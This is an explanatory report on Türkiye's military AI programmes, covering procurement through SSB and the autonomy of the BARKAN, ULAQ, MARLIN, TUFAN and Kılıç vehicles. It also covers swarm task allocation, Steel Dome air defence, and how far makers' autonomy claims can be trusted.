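# Military AI in Türkiye beyond drones: ASELSAN, HAVELSAN and the Defence Industry Agency

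## Who orders and builds the systems, and what "autonomous" means

Türkiye's defence industry has developed military AI beyond its better-known armed drones, including robot vehicles that carry guns, uncrewed boats, swarms (groups of uncrewed vehicles that divide tasks among themselves without a pilot for each) and software that helps commanders find and engage targets. The main buyer is the Defence Industry Agency, officially the Presidency of Defence Industries and usually called SSB, its Turkish initials. Two companies, ASELSAN in electronics and HAVELSAN in software, do a large part of the work, and a foundation tied to the armed forces controls both. Most public information about the systems comes from the companies that sell them.

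### How a weapon project comes about

Suppose the Turkish army wants an armed ground vehicle that drives itself along a patrol route but fires only when an operator gives the command. The request would enter a system that dates from 1985, when Law No. 3238 was passed to equip the forces quickly and develop a modern domestic arms industry. The system consists of the Defence Industry Executive Committee, SSB and the Defence Industry Support Fund, according to SSB's annual performance programme, *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026).

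The committee decides whether Turkish industry should make the vehicle or the state should buy it abroad, and it can instruct SSB to pay for research, a prototype or an advance to the maker. The president of Türkiye chairs the committee, calls its meetings and sets the agenda. The other members are a vice-president, the ministers of finance, the interior, defence and industry, the chief of the general staff and the head of SSB. They work from the Strategic Target Plan for the armed forces, and from the Interior Ministry's security priorities for the gendarmerie, coast guard and police.

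SSB, which has answered directly to the president since 2017, then writes a contract that covers technical and financial terms and takes account of specifications from the force that will use the vehicle. Afterwards SSB checks whether the finished product matches. A requirement that the patrol vehicle's gun cannot fire without an operator's command binds the maker only if the specification or the contract includes it, and outsiders seldom see either document.

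The money comes from the support fund, an account at the central bank that SSB manages. Its main source of revenue is a share of the income, corporate, motor vehicle and inheritance taxes, according to Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish court of accounts. In 2024 the fund took in 215.4 billion lira and spent 171.3 billion, roughly $5 billion at that year's exchange rates. SSB's own budget is much smaller: the agency spent about 1 billion lira in 2024 and has 1.55 billion for 2026. By law that budget may not exceed 2 percent of the fund's income, and it pays only for administration, such as salaries and office costs, and not for weapons, according to SSB's *2026 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu* (2026), a mid-year financial statement.

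The fund is not in the central budget law, so the usual steps for allotting and releasing public money do not apply to it. Sayıştay audits the fund and judged its 2024 accounts reliable in all important respects. But the accounts put 168.2 billion lira, 98 percent of the year's spending, under the single item of goods and services, so readers cannot identify spending on a particular system, such as a robot vehicle. The committee decisions that govern the fund's spending are classified "secret", so SSB left the fund's figures and the details of SSB's advanced-technology projects out of its activity report, *2023 Yılı Faaliyet Raporu* (2024).

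*Mali saydamlık–güvenlik ikileminde Savunma Sanayii Destekleme Fonu* (Sakar and Kıratoğlu, 2026) traces the Defence Industry Support Fund from 2006 to 2024 and finds that its share of public spending and of GDP almost doubled after 2018. The paper describes a dilemma between security and fiscal transparency. The state has mostly put security first and not disclosed what it paid for particular systems. *Turkey begins 2026 with defense spending numbers trending up* (Yaylali, 2026) puts the country's whole defence and security budget for 2026 at the equivalent of $27.34 billion. That is about 30 percent more than the year before, an increase roughly equal to Turkish inflation in 2025.

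SSB had 1,039 staff on 14 October 2025 and ran about 1,400 projects that year. At the end of 2023 it had 1,005 staff and reported just over 850 projects. The number of projects has grown much faster than the staff supervising them, though the ratio is only a rough guide because a project can be anything from a fighter aircraft to a batch of radios. The national development plan earmarks artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, among other technologies, for support.

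### ASELSAN, HAVELSAN and the other builders

ASELSAN was founded in 1975 to make secure military radios and is now Türkiye's largest defence company. Its products include air defence systems, radars, jammers, aircraft electronics, cameras and other optical sensors, and remotely operated gun mounts like those on robot vehicles. It employs more than 13,000 people, according to Shephard Media's *A new philosophy of defence*, which is based on statements by the company's chief executive, Ahmet Akyol. In 2025 it earned more than $4 billion in revenue and spent $1.36 billion on research and development, according to Breaking Defense's *Turkey's Aselsan sees over $4 billion in revenue* (2026).

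The Turkish Armed Forces Foundation controls ASELSAN with a 74.2 percent stake, Daily Sabah reports. The other 25.8 percent trades on the Istanbul stock exchange, according to the profile *ASELSAN Elektronik Sanayi ve Ticaret A.Ş* in FinancialReports, a database of company filings. ASELSAN describes itself to investors as an establishment of the foundation.

HAVELSAN is mainly a software company. It has worked on the armed forces' command, control and simulation systems for three decades and has more recently moved into uncrewed vehicles for air, land and sea, according to *Havelsan*, a short company profile from Robotics Press. It also makes business software. When OYAK (2025), the Turkish military's pension fund, announced a partnership around one such product, it identified HAVELSAN as a subsidiary of the same foundation that controls ASELSAN.

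SSB is a customer of the two companies and, judging by Sayıştay's list of its shareholdings, has no direct stake in either. It does own 45 percent of the aircraft maker Turkish Aerospace, 34 percent of the engineering firm STM and 15 percent of TRtest, which tests and certifies equipment. The agency buys from some firms that it partly owns and from others that belong to a foundation close to the armed forces. These ties are not evidence that anyone has rigged a test, but they mean that SSB's praise for a Turkish system is not an outside opinion.

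Other firms build some of the best-known vehicles. HAVELSAN sells a ground robot called BARKAN, but ULAQ, probably the most publicised of the Turkish armed boats, comes from Ares Shipyard and Meteksan Defence. A vehicle builder may also buy its gun mount from one company and its software from another, so it may not have written the code that picks out targets.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Akyol told Shephard Media that AI gives ASELSAN's products "intelligent situational awareness and autonomous decision-making across multi-domain operations". The article appeared in the publisher's "Industry Spotlights", a series in which manufacturers present their own work. "Autonomous decision-making" could describe a radio that changes frequency to escape a jammer, a boat that steers around a buoy, or a gun that chooses whom to shoot. Publicity tends to treat three largely separate abilities as one: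 moving without a driver, recognising a target, and deciding to attack.

The patrol vehicle moves without a driver. Satellite positioning and motion sensors give its location, cameras or laser scanners pick up obstacles, and software plans a path around them. This is hard off-road, where there are no lane markings, tall grass looks solid and a puddle may hide a deep hole. An enemy can also jam the satellite signal. But the same software could drive a supply truck, and if it failed, the vehicle would end up in a ditch with no weapon fired.

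Engineers train target-recognition software on large numbers of labelled pictures. The software then draws a box around an object in the vehicle's camera footage, gives it a label such as "person" or "truck", and scores how well the image fits that label. Someone has to choose the score at which the operator gets an alert. Lowering it means fewer real threats are missed but produces more false alarms. Even a correct label doesn't establish that someone is a threat, because "person with rifle" fits a soldier, a shepherd guarding a flock and a fighter who is trying to surrender. On the patrol vehicle, this software is decision support, meaning that it sorts data or proposes actions and leaves the choice to a person.

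On the patrol vehicle, the operator decides whether to attack an object that the software has marked with a box on the screen. Once the driving and recognition software works, removing the operator would be technically easy, though not necessarily safe or lawful. The program could fire whenever the recognition score passed a set value. The vehicle would look the same from outside, so a video of a robot driving up to a target and hitting it does not show whether a person or the program fired.

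An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The patrol vehicle does not qualify, however well it drives. Even a crude machine that a soldier steers entirely by remote control qualifies if its gun automatically shoots at anything warm that crosses a line.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it may attack unless a person stops it. The patrol vehicle has a human in the loop.

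If the operator looks away or a jammer cuts the radio link, the patrol vehicle does not fire. A version with a human on the loop would fire, because it needs no approval and shoots unless the operator stops it. It would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, and the operator's veto would work only while the link held and the operator was paying attention. Human-on-the-loop control appeals most against fast threats such as incoming missiles, which could hit before an operator approved a shot.

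"In the loop" can also describe very different arrangements, so a maker who uses the phrase without details has said little about the operator's role. Two operators may both approve every attack, but one watches a single vehicle and has a minute to study each picture, while the other watches ten and has three seconds per alert, with little to go on except the software's label. The scope of the approval matters too. An operator who approves a shot at one particular man on the hillside has chosen the target. If the operator instead clears the vehicle to engage any armed person in the valley for the next hour, the software chooses the targets, and "human in the loop" is no longer an accurate description.

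### From the trade fair to the battlefield

How far a system has got is a separate matter from how much it does alone. Five stages are enough to place most systems.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence beyond the maker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Shown at a fair | The maker has displayed the system or a model of it | Visitors' photographs and press reports |
| Tried in the field | The system has moved, sensed or fired outside the factory | Results with numbers, or an account from the force that watched |
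| Under contract | A customer has signed for development or delivery | The customer's announcement or a stock exchange filing |
| In service | A force has accepted the system and its units operate it | The force's own statement, or pictures of units using it |
| Used in combat | A force has used it against an enemy | A dated incident, with footage or accounts from those involved |

Akyol says that ASELSAN unveiled EJDERHA, an electromagnetic weapon against drones, at the IDEF fair in Istanbul in July 2025. The company's word is enough to establish what it exhibited, since anyone at the fair could have looked. But a display cannot establish that a weapon works, and some exhibits are mock-ups.

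A company's report of a field trial can be truthful and still prove little, because the company chose the ground, the weather, the target and which run to film. A useful report would give the distance, the number of attempts, the failures and which functions a person controlled. Official sources can give just as little detail. SSB's activity report for 2023 says in one sentence, in a list of the year's successes, that the uncrewed jet KIZILELMA had completed its flight and manoeuvre tests.

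Company statements are most reliable about contracts, at least in ASELSAN's case, because a listed company has to disclose major orders to its investors. These disclosures may still leave out details. In its 2025 results, ASELSAN mentioned a $410 million contract with "a NATO member state", and Breaking Defense identified the customer as Poland and the goods as electronic warfare equipment. SSB can also order research or a prototype, so "under contract" may mean only that the state has paid for one experimental vehicle, with no further commitment.

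A manufacturer is a more reliable source on whether its systems were delivered than on whether they are being used. Akyol reported that the armed forces received 47 systems worth $460 million in August 2025 for Steel Dome, the programme to link Türkiye's air defences into one network, at a ceremony that President Erdoğan attended. The public ceremony makes the delivery credible, but it doesn't show whether crews have trained, spare parts have arrived or the equipment is in daily use. Only the armed forces can say so with authority.

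Manufacturers' claims are least reliable when they concern combat. Companies use "combat-proven" as a selling point, their staff usually did not see the engagement, and the army that did may prefer not to discuss it. Even good evidence of a strike tends not to show whether a person or a program chose the target.

Systems do not always go through the stages in order. A company may win a contract with a drawing, and an army at war may send a prototype to the front. Parts of the same vehicle can also be at different stages. The patrol vehicle could be in service for years, with soldiers steering it by remote control, while its self-driving software is still being tested on a range and its target recognition exists only in a brochure. A headline announcing that an autonomous vehicle had entered service would then be misleading, because the vehicle in service would not drive itself.

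## Robot ground vehicles, uncrewed boats and swarms

Türkiye has robot vehicles in service on land and armed uncrewed boats at sea. In 2026 it moved to buy about 100 boats that explode against their targets. The makers of these machines publish much more about how they move than about who picks their targets.

### BARKAN on land

HAVELSAN's BARKAN, a medium-sized uncrewed ground vehicle that can carry a gun, comes close to the patrol vehicle imagined earlier. The armed forces took the first version into their inventory in 2023, and in May 2025 HAVELSAN announced that SSB had decided on mass production. HAVELSAN wrote in ASDNews' *BARKAN, the 1st Mass-Produced UGV in Its Class* that the vehicle had achieved "successful outcomes in all activities within real operational zones". It gave no place, date or unit, so the claim is weak evidence of use in combat.

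The company also called BARKAN "Level 1 autonomous" without explaining the scale. The best-known scale for cars, published by the engineering association SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 1, software helps with either steering or speed while a person does the rest of the driving. If HAVELSAN meant something similar, soldiers mostly drive the mass-produced version by remote control. But other scales exist, and a driving scale would not cover the gun.

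HAVELSAN's BARKAN 3 uncrewed ground vehicle appeared at the SAHA fair in Istanbul in May 2026 with a 12.7 mm weapon, a heavy machine-gun calibre. It reaches 25 km/h and runs for five hours at full load, according to Breaking Defense's *Havelsan unveils Barkan 3 unmanned ground vehicle*. HAVELSAN and SSB signed a contract amendment at the fair to cover the new version. HAVELSAN says the vehicle can drive without satellite navigation and has jam-resistant radio links and AI-supported software that combines data from several sensors (EDR Magazine, *HAVELSAN advances BARKAN UGV family with version 3 at SAHA Expo*, 2026).

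In the same text, HAVELSAN promises "human in the loop control for critical decisions" but does not list those decisions. Opening fire is presumably one of them, though the company does not specify whether the operator would approve each shot. The first BARKAN entered service in 2023, while version 3, which has the more ambitious software, was under contract in May 2026.

### Armed boats: ULAQ, MARLIN and SANCAR

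Ares Shipyard and Meteksan Defence developed the ULAQ uncrewed boat with their own money and presented the design in 2020. They planned to arm it with four Cirit and two L-UMTAS guided missiles and to let crews control it from land vehicles or ships, according to C4 Defence (2020). The 11-metre prototype entered the water at Antalya in February 2021, and early tests covered seakeeping and manoeuvring, Yaylali reported in *Turkey's ULAQ armed USV prototype enters sea trials*. In October 2023, two ULAQ boats worked with a frigate, coast guard boats, a drone and a special operations team in a NATO exercise, according to Army Recognition (2025).

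SSB ordered uncrewed boats for the navy through separate prototype contracts with several shipyards, each boat for a different role, according to Janes (2024). A commissioned type may therefore consist of one experimental boat. ULAQ joined the fleet on 21 December 2025 as the navy's fifth type of uncrewed boat, after MARLIN, SANCAR, SALVO and ALBATROS, according to Naval News' *Turkish Navy receives new submarine, landing ship and USV during major ceremony* (2025). The navy's ULAQ has a remotely operated 12.7 mm gun from the Turkish company BEST DEFENCE, according to C4 Defence's *The Marine Type RCWS, developed by BEST DEFENCE* (2026).

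Qatar's coast guard was the first foreign customer, and the firing arrangement on its boat is the clearest. Operators at a station on shore watch the boat and direct its ASELSAN-made 12.7 mm gun, according to Naval News' *Qatar Coast Guard takes delivery of first ULAQ Armed USV*. Meteksan's software handles navigation, and the boat can run missions in autonomous, semi-autonomous or remote-controlled mode. Naval News does not explain what the autonomous mode permits the gun to do. Its dates are also hard to reconcile. It reports a contract in October 2024, arrival in Qatar that December and delivery a full year later, but two months is very little time to build and ship a new boat.

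MARLIN, from ASELSAN and Sefine Shipyard, entered service on 19 January 2024, almost two years before ULAQ, and was the Turkish Navy's first uncrewed boat. It has a 12.7 mm weapon and electronic warfare equipment, used to detect or jam enemy signals, according to Defence Blog. In May 2024 it sailed with warships in a national exercise for the first time. The navy controlled it by satellite, and it spent three days on electronic warfare and surveillance, according to a defence ministry statement reported by Tringham (2024) in *Marlin USV deploys with surface warships for first time during Turkish naval exercise*. The ministry's statement is better evidence than a company video because it gives the boat's name, the dates and the task.

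MARLIN has since gained new equipment faster than results have been published. In August 2025 its makers fitted it with the Çakır cruise missile, according to DefenseMirror's *Turkey Integrates Cakır Cruise Missile into Marlin Armed Unmanned Marine Vehicle* (2025). In November SSB head Haluk Görgün announced that an electronic warfare version had passed its tests, according to C4 Defence's *MARLİN 100 EW Unmanned Surface Vehicle Successfully Completes Tests* (2025). ASELSAN has also published details of a version with sonar for hunting submarines, TurDef reports. At a NATO innovation event coordinated by SSB, MARLIN searched for floating mines, according to Daily Sabah.

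In August 2026, a MARLIN uncrewed boat laid a training version of the Turkish Malaman mine near Erdek naval base, in a trial that tested both autonomous and remote-controlled laying. *Marlin USV demonstrates mine-laying capability* (Yaylali, 2026) reports that the work took about 12 months and produced a launching system and software for both modes. Mines complicate debates about autonomy because an armed mine explodes when a ship sets it off, without anyone approving that particular ship. People decide where and when to lay the mine, but an autonomous minelayer could take over part of that decision if nobody fixes the positions beforehand.

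SANCAR is HAVELSAN's armed boat. The navy had commissioned it by December 2025, according to Naval News. Its sea trials and control arrangements have received less attention than those of ULAQ and MARLIN.

ASELSAN also sells equipment for other countries' boats. In January 2026 it announced contracts worth $171 million with customers in the Asia-Pacific region for communication systems and payloads (the sensors, weapons or other equipment that a boat carries). Daily Sabah's *Türkiye increases its footprint in naval drone exports* (2026) gives no breakdown of the sum. On 1 December 2026 ASELSAN and the Chilean state shipbuilder ASMAR unveiled KAUX, an electric boat that plans its own route and avoids obstacles. They intend it for coastal patrol, port security, and search and rescue, according to Anadolu Agency's *ASELSAN'dan Şili'de insansız deniz sistemlerinde işbirliği*, and the announcement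 mentions no weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan expands maritime cooperation with Chile* reports that the two companies signed a development and production agreement but did not disclose its value.

### Boats and underwater vehicles built to explode

A one-way attack vehicle strikes by steering into its target. An operator who wants to call off the attack must do so before impact, over a link that an enemy will try to jam. Makers therefore have a strong reason to let the vehicle complete the attack without the link.

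ASELSAN developed TUFAN with Ares Shipyard, which led the boat's design and construction. The vessel carries an explosive charge equivalent to one Mk 82, a common aircraft bomb of about 227 kg. ASELSAN unveiled it in May 2026. Naval News' *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026* (2026) reports that Ares launched one in August and announced that it had completed sea trials, but did not say where the trials took place, how long they lasted or which systems were involved. The companies also had not published the boat's degree of autonomy or how it is controlled.

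A supplier listing, Unmanned Systems Technology's *TUFAN*, gives more detail. It describes "AI and image-based target detection and engagement for autonomous attack profiles" and operation without satellite navigation or communications. Taken literally, TUFAN can find and ram a target that no person is watching, which would make it an autonomous weapon unless the operator has already selected the particular ship. The listing is sales copy and describes no test, but it describes much more autonomy than "human in the loop" implies.

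Two other boats resemble TUFAN in this. Defence Blog's *Turkish Navy to get drone boats* reports that KAMA, a one-way boat in the ULAQ family, carries 200 kg of explosive and has an "autonomous target selection algorithm" meant to work under jamming. Yeni Akit's *Kamikaze İDA ULAQ-6 KAMA denizlerde fırtına gibi esiyor!* (2026) reports that KAMA's makers published technical details of the current model, ULAQ-6 KAMA, in November 2026. HAVELSAN's ÇAKA, a boat that can also travel submerged, identifies targets by comparing camera images with a stored library. It explodes on contact or when the operator triggers it, according to Janes, so the explosion itself does not always need a human command. A person may still have chosen the target, but the boat would not need the image library if the operator always identified targets.

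Human control is hardest to keep under water, because radio waves barely penetrate the sea and sound carries too little data for good live video. ASELSAN's one-way underwater vehicle, Kılıç, comes in two sizes. The smaller one, Kılıç 10, can trail a fibre-optic cable through which an operator controls it. Both can also operate fully autonomously, with AI-supported target detection, according to Yaylali (2026), in *SAHA 2026*. One person can operate Kılıç 10. Boats can launch the larger Kılıç 200, whose intended targets include ports, undersea infrastructure and offshore energy sites, according to ASELSAN's sponsored text in Naval News' *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (2026).

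A submerged Kılıç 200 that is far from its operator can send back little for the operator to judge. Surfacing would restore the radio link and let it use its cameras, but would also make it easier to spot. For a fixed target such as a pier, the operator could choose the coordinates before launch, which would keep human control fairly solid. For a moving ship, the software would have to recognise the target on arrival. Anadolu Agency's *İnsansız su altı sistemleri Deringöz ve Kılıç 10* reported that Kılıç 10 made a demonstration run in the water in August 2026, though moving through water is much easier to demonstrate than finding the right ship.

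Satellite positioning does not work under water, so HAVELSAN's AVISTA project is developing sensors and software that let a vehicle work out its position, map its surroundings in three dimensions and inspect a ship's hull. HAVELSAN is funding the research itself, partly because foreign sensors are expensive and hard to import. In August 2026 the company was still testing on a remotely operated vehicle; it had yet to begin sea trials and planned products for 2027, according to Naval News' *HAVELSAN Unveils AVISTA, New Underwater Autonomy Project* (2026). HAVELSAN plans to use the results in ÇAKA and other vehicles.

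The makers' figures, with distances converted to kilometres, compare as follows.

| Vessel | Length | Range or endurance | Weapon | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAQ, Qatar's version | 11 m | 400 km | 12.7 mm gun | In service |
| MARLIN | 15 m | 740 km | 12.7 mm gun, electronic warfare equipment | In service |
| TUFAN | 8.1 m | 370 km | Explosive warhead | Tried at sea, according to its builder |
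| ÇAKA | 8.5 m | 250 km | Explosive charge | In development |
| Kılıç 10 | 1.2 m | 19 km | Explosive warhead | Shown running in the water |
| Kılıç 200 | 3.5 m | 185 km, or 370 km with an extra battery | Explosive warhead | Shown at a fair |
| KAUX | 6.3 m | 24 hours | None announced | Shown at a fair |

TUFAN may soon move beyond its present stage. *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval drones for swarm attacks* (Yaylali, 2026) reports that the Defence Industry Executive Committee decided in February 2026 to buy 100 one-way boats. ASELSAN would supply 40, STM 32 and HAVELSAN 32. These shares add up to 104 because the navy wants to use the boats in groups of four and SSB will have to adjust the total. As of August neither ASELSAN nor Ares had announced an order, so the decision may not yet have led to a signed contract.

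Ozberk's *Denizkurdu-I/2026* (2026) reports that the navy's commander, Admiral Ercüment Tatlıoğlu, told journalists during a large exercise in 2026 that the navy was taking one-way boats into its inventory and testing tactics for using them with other uncrewed systems. He did not name a model. In October 2026, an explosive-laden boat called PİRANA made an attack run in a naval exercise off Antalya, according to Anadolu Agency's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026).

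### How a swarm divides its work

Suppose an operator sends four one-way boats against a patrol ship and a fuel jetty and wants two to attack each. The boats constantly broadcast their position and condition to one another. The software on each boat uses this data to calculate how many minutes every boat needs to reach each target.

| Boat | To the ship | To the jetty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
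| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 5 |

The best split sends A and C to the ship and B and D to the jetty, for 22 minutes of travel in total. Although B is closer to the ship, sending it there would leave C with the long trip to the jetty and raise the total to 26 minutes. All four boats run the same calculation on the same data and get the same answer, so the group needs no leader whose loss would stop it.

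If the defenders sink A at the start, the others detect that its messages have stopped, drop it from the list and calculate again. If the operator has ranked the ship first, B turns towards the ship to join C, and D goes on to the jetty alone. Jamming makes this harder because a silent boat may be intact but out of contact. Such a boat carries on with the old plan while the rest follow a new one, and three boats may end up chasing the same ship. Designers usually accept some duplication because the alternative is leaving a target unattacked.

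In this example, the software decides which boat goes where, but the operator chose both targets. If the boats' cameras detected a second ship and the software added it to the list, the software would have chosen a target.

### Swarm trials and who chose the targets

SSB's innovation division started a research programme on swarms of boats, and ASELSAN funded its own entry, Albatros-S, which it showed in 2021. The boats shared sensor data and steered around obstacles without central control, and ASELSAN claimed they needed no user intervention. Albatros-S was unarmed and ASELSAN had no plans to arm it, according to Janes (2021), so the boats made decisions only about steering. TUFAN, which carries a warhead, and STM's rival boat, Yaktu, also share data and divide tasks among themselves, according to Yaylali.

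HAVELSAN groups its work under the name "Digital Troops", a concept in which uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles operate together. In one demonstration for senior officials, it used a swarm of POYRAZ quadcopters, which are small four-rotor drones. The swarm split into groups with separate targets, and each group dived in unison. Faulty drones dropped out and the rest continued, even though the organisers simulated lost communications, according to HAVELSAN's account in EDR Magazine's *HAVELSAN showcases autonomous swarm drone capabilities under its “Digital Troops” concept*.

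HAVELSAN says the approach and the engagement ran "without the need for operator intervention". The munitions armed themselves only when a program, rather than a person, determined that preset conditions were met. Its chief executive, Mehmet Akif Nacar, described one operator giving the swarm its task and the swarm then carrying it out "in a fully autonomous manner".

That leaves open who chose the targets. HAVELSAN says surveillance drones and other sensors supplied target data, which the swarm's software then processed. If a person had already marked the targets on a map, the swarm did what the boats in the example did. If the software chose targets from the sensor data, the demonstration involved an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. HAVELSAN's phrase "autonomous targeting" suggests that the software chose them, or at least that the company wants it to. The company staged the demonstration,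 and its account doesn't give the number of drones or failed runs.

A person was more visibly in charge in a test in October 2026. USV-12, a boat from the Turkish firm VN Maritime, navigated autonomously. A SAGAN drone took off from the boat on its own and dropped a 60 mm mortar round on "a designated target", with "target engagement under operator control", according to the HAVELSAN press release in Naval News' *HAVELSAN Demonstrates Coordinated Unmanned Air and Maritime Operations* (2026). The Turkish version, in Anadolu Agency's *İnsansız hava ve deniz araçları "ortak akılda" buluştu*, has the same wording on operator control. Most likely, a person chose the target while software steered the boat and flew the drone, though HAVELSAN did not describe what the operator saw or had to approve. The test involved one boat and one drone, so it tested coordination more than swarming.

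HAVELSAN's mixed swarms of ground vehicles and aircraft are at an earlier stage than its publicity sometimes suggests. In May 2026 a company vice-president, Sevket Unal, told Breaking Defense that field trials had "just started with eight units" and that future swarms would have tens of units. Unal also said that a combination of BARKAN 3 and the company's BAHA and BOZBEY drones was "ready for deployment" and could reach the forces in 2026. Both statements can be true if "ready" means that the software works with a handful of vehicles.

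The closest follow-up was the October exercise off Antalya. Anadolu Agency reported that uncrewed ground and air vehicles took part in the urban combat phase, but it did not identify the ground vehicles or mention a swarm. Soldiers could have steered each machine separately, so the exercise does not show that the BARKAN 3 swarm had reached the armed forces.

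## AI in air defence, naval command and surveillance

In air defence, the radar that finds a target and the weapon that shoots it down may be many kilometres apart, so software and radio links connect them. Türkiye's largest project of this kind is Steel Dome, which ASELSAN leads. HAVELSAN makes software that does a similar job aboard warships, and both companies sell tools that search video and other sensor data. Some of these products only advise an operator, while others can fire without one. ASELSAN often calls the latter autonomous without describing what the operator still does.

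### From radar contact to shot

When a drone and a cruise missile are heading for a power station, radars detect them by their echoes and thermal cameras by their heat. The drone is harder to detect because it flies low and its echo resembles a large bird's.

Next, software fuses the data from all the sensors into one picture. If two radars report contacts 200 metres apart, the software must determine whether they are one aircraft or two. It compares the gap with the radars' normal measuring error and checks whether the contacts share a speed and heading. The crew would not see the second aircraft if the software merged two into one, and could waste a missile if it counted one as two.

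The software then classifies each object by its speed, height, echo and camera image, and ranks the threats by urgency. The drone is 10 km away and flies at 150 km/h, so it will arrive in four minutes. The cruise missile is 40 km away but flies at 800 km/h and will arrive in three minutes, so the software ranks it first.

The choice of weapon depends on range and cost. Fiorenza's *Aselsan details Steel Dome air-defence system* lists ranges of at least 100 km for the SİPER missile system, 40 km and 15 km for two versions of HİSAR, and up to 4 km for KORKUT guns. The software might assign a HİSAR to the cruise missile and leave the drone to a jammer, which uses no ammunition. Jamming fails if the drone's pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable, and then a gun has to shoot it down. A person or a program then approves the shot, and the weapon engages. If it misses, the target goes back on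 the list.

ASELSAN says it uses AI at every step of air defence except approval. Its chief executive, Akyol, told Hill in *Triple target* that AI improves detection, recognition, identification and engagement, and also mentioned AI-assisted prioritisation at short range. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkey sees nascent ‘Steel Dome’ as deterrent, export money maker*, reports that Steel Dome's command software, HAKİM, uses machine learning to combine data into a single picture. Roukoz (2026), in *Aselsan showcased its Steel Dome multi-layer shield*, calls HAKİM "AI-enabled" and says it evaluates threats and assigns weapons.

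"AI-enabled" may mean little when applied to threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Ranking threats by arrival time only requires dividing distance by speed, and ASELSAN already advertised both functions in its 2017 brochure *Medium Range Air Defense Missile System HISAR-O*, seven years before Steel Dome. The label would fit whether HAKİM does this work with trained models or with ordinary rules written by engineers.

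### Steel Dome and HAKİM

The Defence Industry Executive Committee approved Steel Dome on 6 August 2024. The first announcement described a system that would have AI features and protect all of Türkiye's airspace, according to Breaking Defense's *Turkey unveils concept for Iron Dome competitor Steel Dome* (2024).

A Steel Dome battalion has one large surveillance radar and one command station, which control three fire units. Each fire unit has a control radar and three launchers, according to Breaking Defense's *A 'modern concept'*, an account of a press tour for which ASELSAN paid travel costs. HAKİM works above the battalions and exchanges data with them over the TURAN radio network and the T-Link data link. Roukoz reports that these links allow shared engagements and let commanders give batteries new tasks. If a hill blocks one unit's radar, for example, the unit could in principle fire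 using another radar's data.

ASELSAN officials told journalists on the tour that Steel Dome's AI supports decision making. Akyol went further in the promotional interview with Shephard Media, claiming that Steel Dome learns from operations and adjusts "defensive postures autonomously". Adjusting posture could mean turning a radar or giving a battery permission to fire. Neither account establishes whether HAKİM can order a launch without a person. *Air defense in the age of saturation* (Kasapoğlu, 2026), a favourable analysis, describes AI that shortens the time commanders need to make decisions, which suggests that people still make them.

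### Deliveries and what is missing

President Erdoğan described the 47 systems that the armed forces received in August 2025 as "47 vehicles", according to AFP's *Erdogan jubilant as 'Steel Dome' air defence system delivered to military* (2025), so they made up fewer than 47 complete units. A battalion with the layout above needs 14 items: nine launchers, four radars and a command station. If each item is one vehicle, 47 vehicles would equip about three battalions, and probably fewer because the delivery mixed several types of equipment.

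In May 2026 Akyol said that ASELSAN aimed to deliver more than 150 components that year and to raise deliveries by 50 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye to see deliveries ramp up for its 'Steel Dome' in 2026* (2026). That implies about 100 components in 2025, so the August ceremony probably covered only part of that year's deliveries. These counts are imprecise, however, because a "component" can be an early-warning radar or a much smaller item.

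Much of Steel Dome is still on order. ASELSAN signed a €1.65 billion contract with SSB in 2025 for deliveries from 2027 to 2031. According to Helou's *Aselsan lands $900M deal to help Turkey build Steel Dome air defense* (2026), a further €780 million contract followed in June 2026, with deliveries from 2028 to 2032, but ASELSAN's announcement did not make clear what it would supply. In October the company announced contracts worth another €2.46 billion, its largest announcement so far, but gave no delivery schedule. Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan secures new contracts for Steel Dome* (2026) puts the total value of the year's four announcements at about €5.72 billion.

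TRENDS expects testing and full coverage to take until the 2030s, although individual weapons are already in service (*Türkiye’s Steel Dome Air Defense Solution*). Anadolu Agency's explainer *Türkiye’nin Gökyüzündeki Savunma Kalkanı "Çelik Kubbe"*, updated in August 2026, still describes a fully integrated network as the next stage. Steel Dome may never have a clear completion date. In an interview with Fiorenza (2026, *Aselsan sees Steel Dome evolving into broader nationwide air defence architecture*), Akyol called it "a living and continuously evolving concept".

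### Iranian missiles and NATO's defences

The most serious gap is in ballistic missile defence, which Türkiye needed in March 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean shot down missiles fired towards Türkiye on 4, 9 and 13 March (Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences intercepted third missile from Iran*). Debris from the second missile landed in empty fields in Gaziantep province and hurt nobody (Associated Press, 2026, *NATO defenses shoot down ballistic missile in Turkey*). On 30 March the Turkish defence ministry said NATO had shot down a fourth missile, which had entered Turkish airspace (Toksabay and Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile*). Iran denied targeting Türkiye.

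Akyol had told Hill that Steel Dome would be effective against "multiple ballistic missile attacks". The defence analyst Kozan Erkan said in Turkish Minute's *Intercepted Iranian missile revives debate over Turkey’s ballistic defense gap* (2026) that Türkiye's current SİPER and HİSAR systems can hit aircraft, drones and some cruise missiles but cannot shoot down a ballistic missile launched from Iran. Both statements can be true if Akyol meant the finished network. The newer SİPER versions that might stop such missiles are at an early stage. In May 2026 Akyol said that ASELSAN had "just discussed" SİPER-3 and SİPER-4 with its partners.

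For now, Türkiye relies on its allies' equipment. A US-owned radar at Kürecik, in eastern Türkiye, tracks Iranian missiles early in their flight and passes the data to NATO. A Spanish Patriot missile battery was already at İncirlik air base, and in March NATO sent another to the Kürecik area, according to *NATO sends Patriot system to protect key air-defense radar in Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026).

A NATO spokesman said the alliance's personnel took less than ten minutes to identify the first missile, confirm its path, alert the defences and launch an interceptor. The response was fast enough even with people involved. A ballistic missile is very fast, but early-warning radar can detect it at a great distance.

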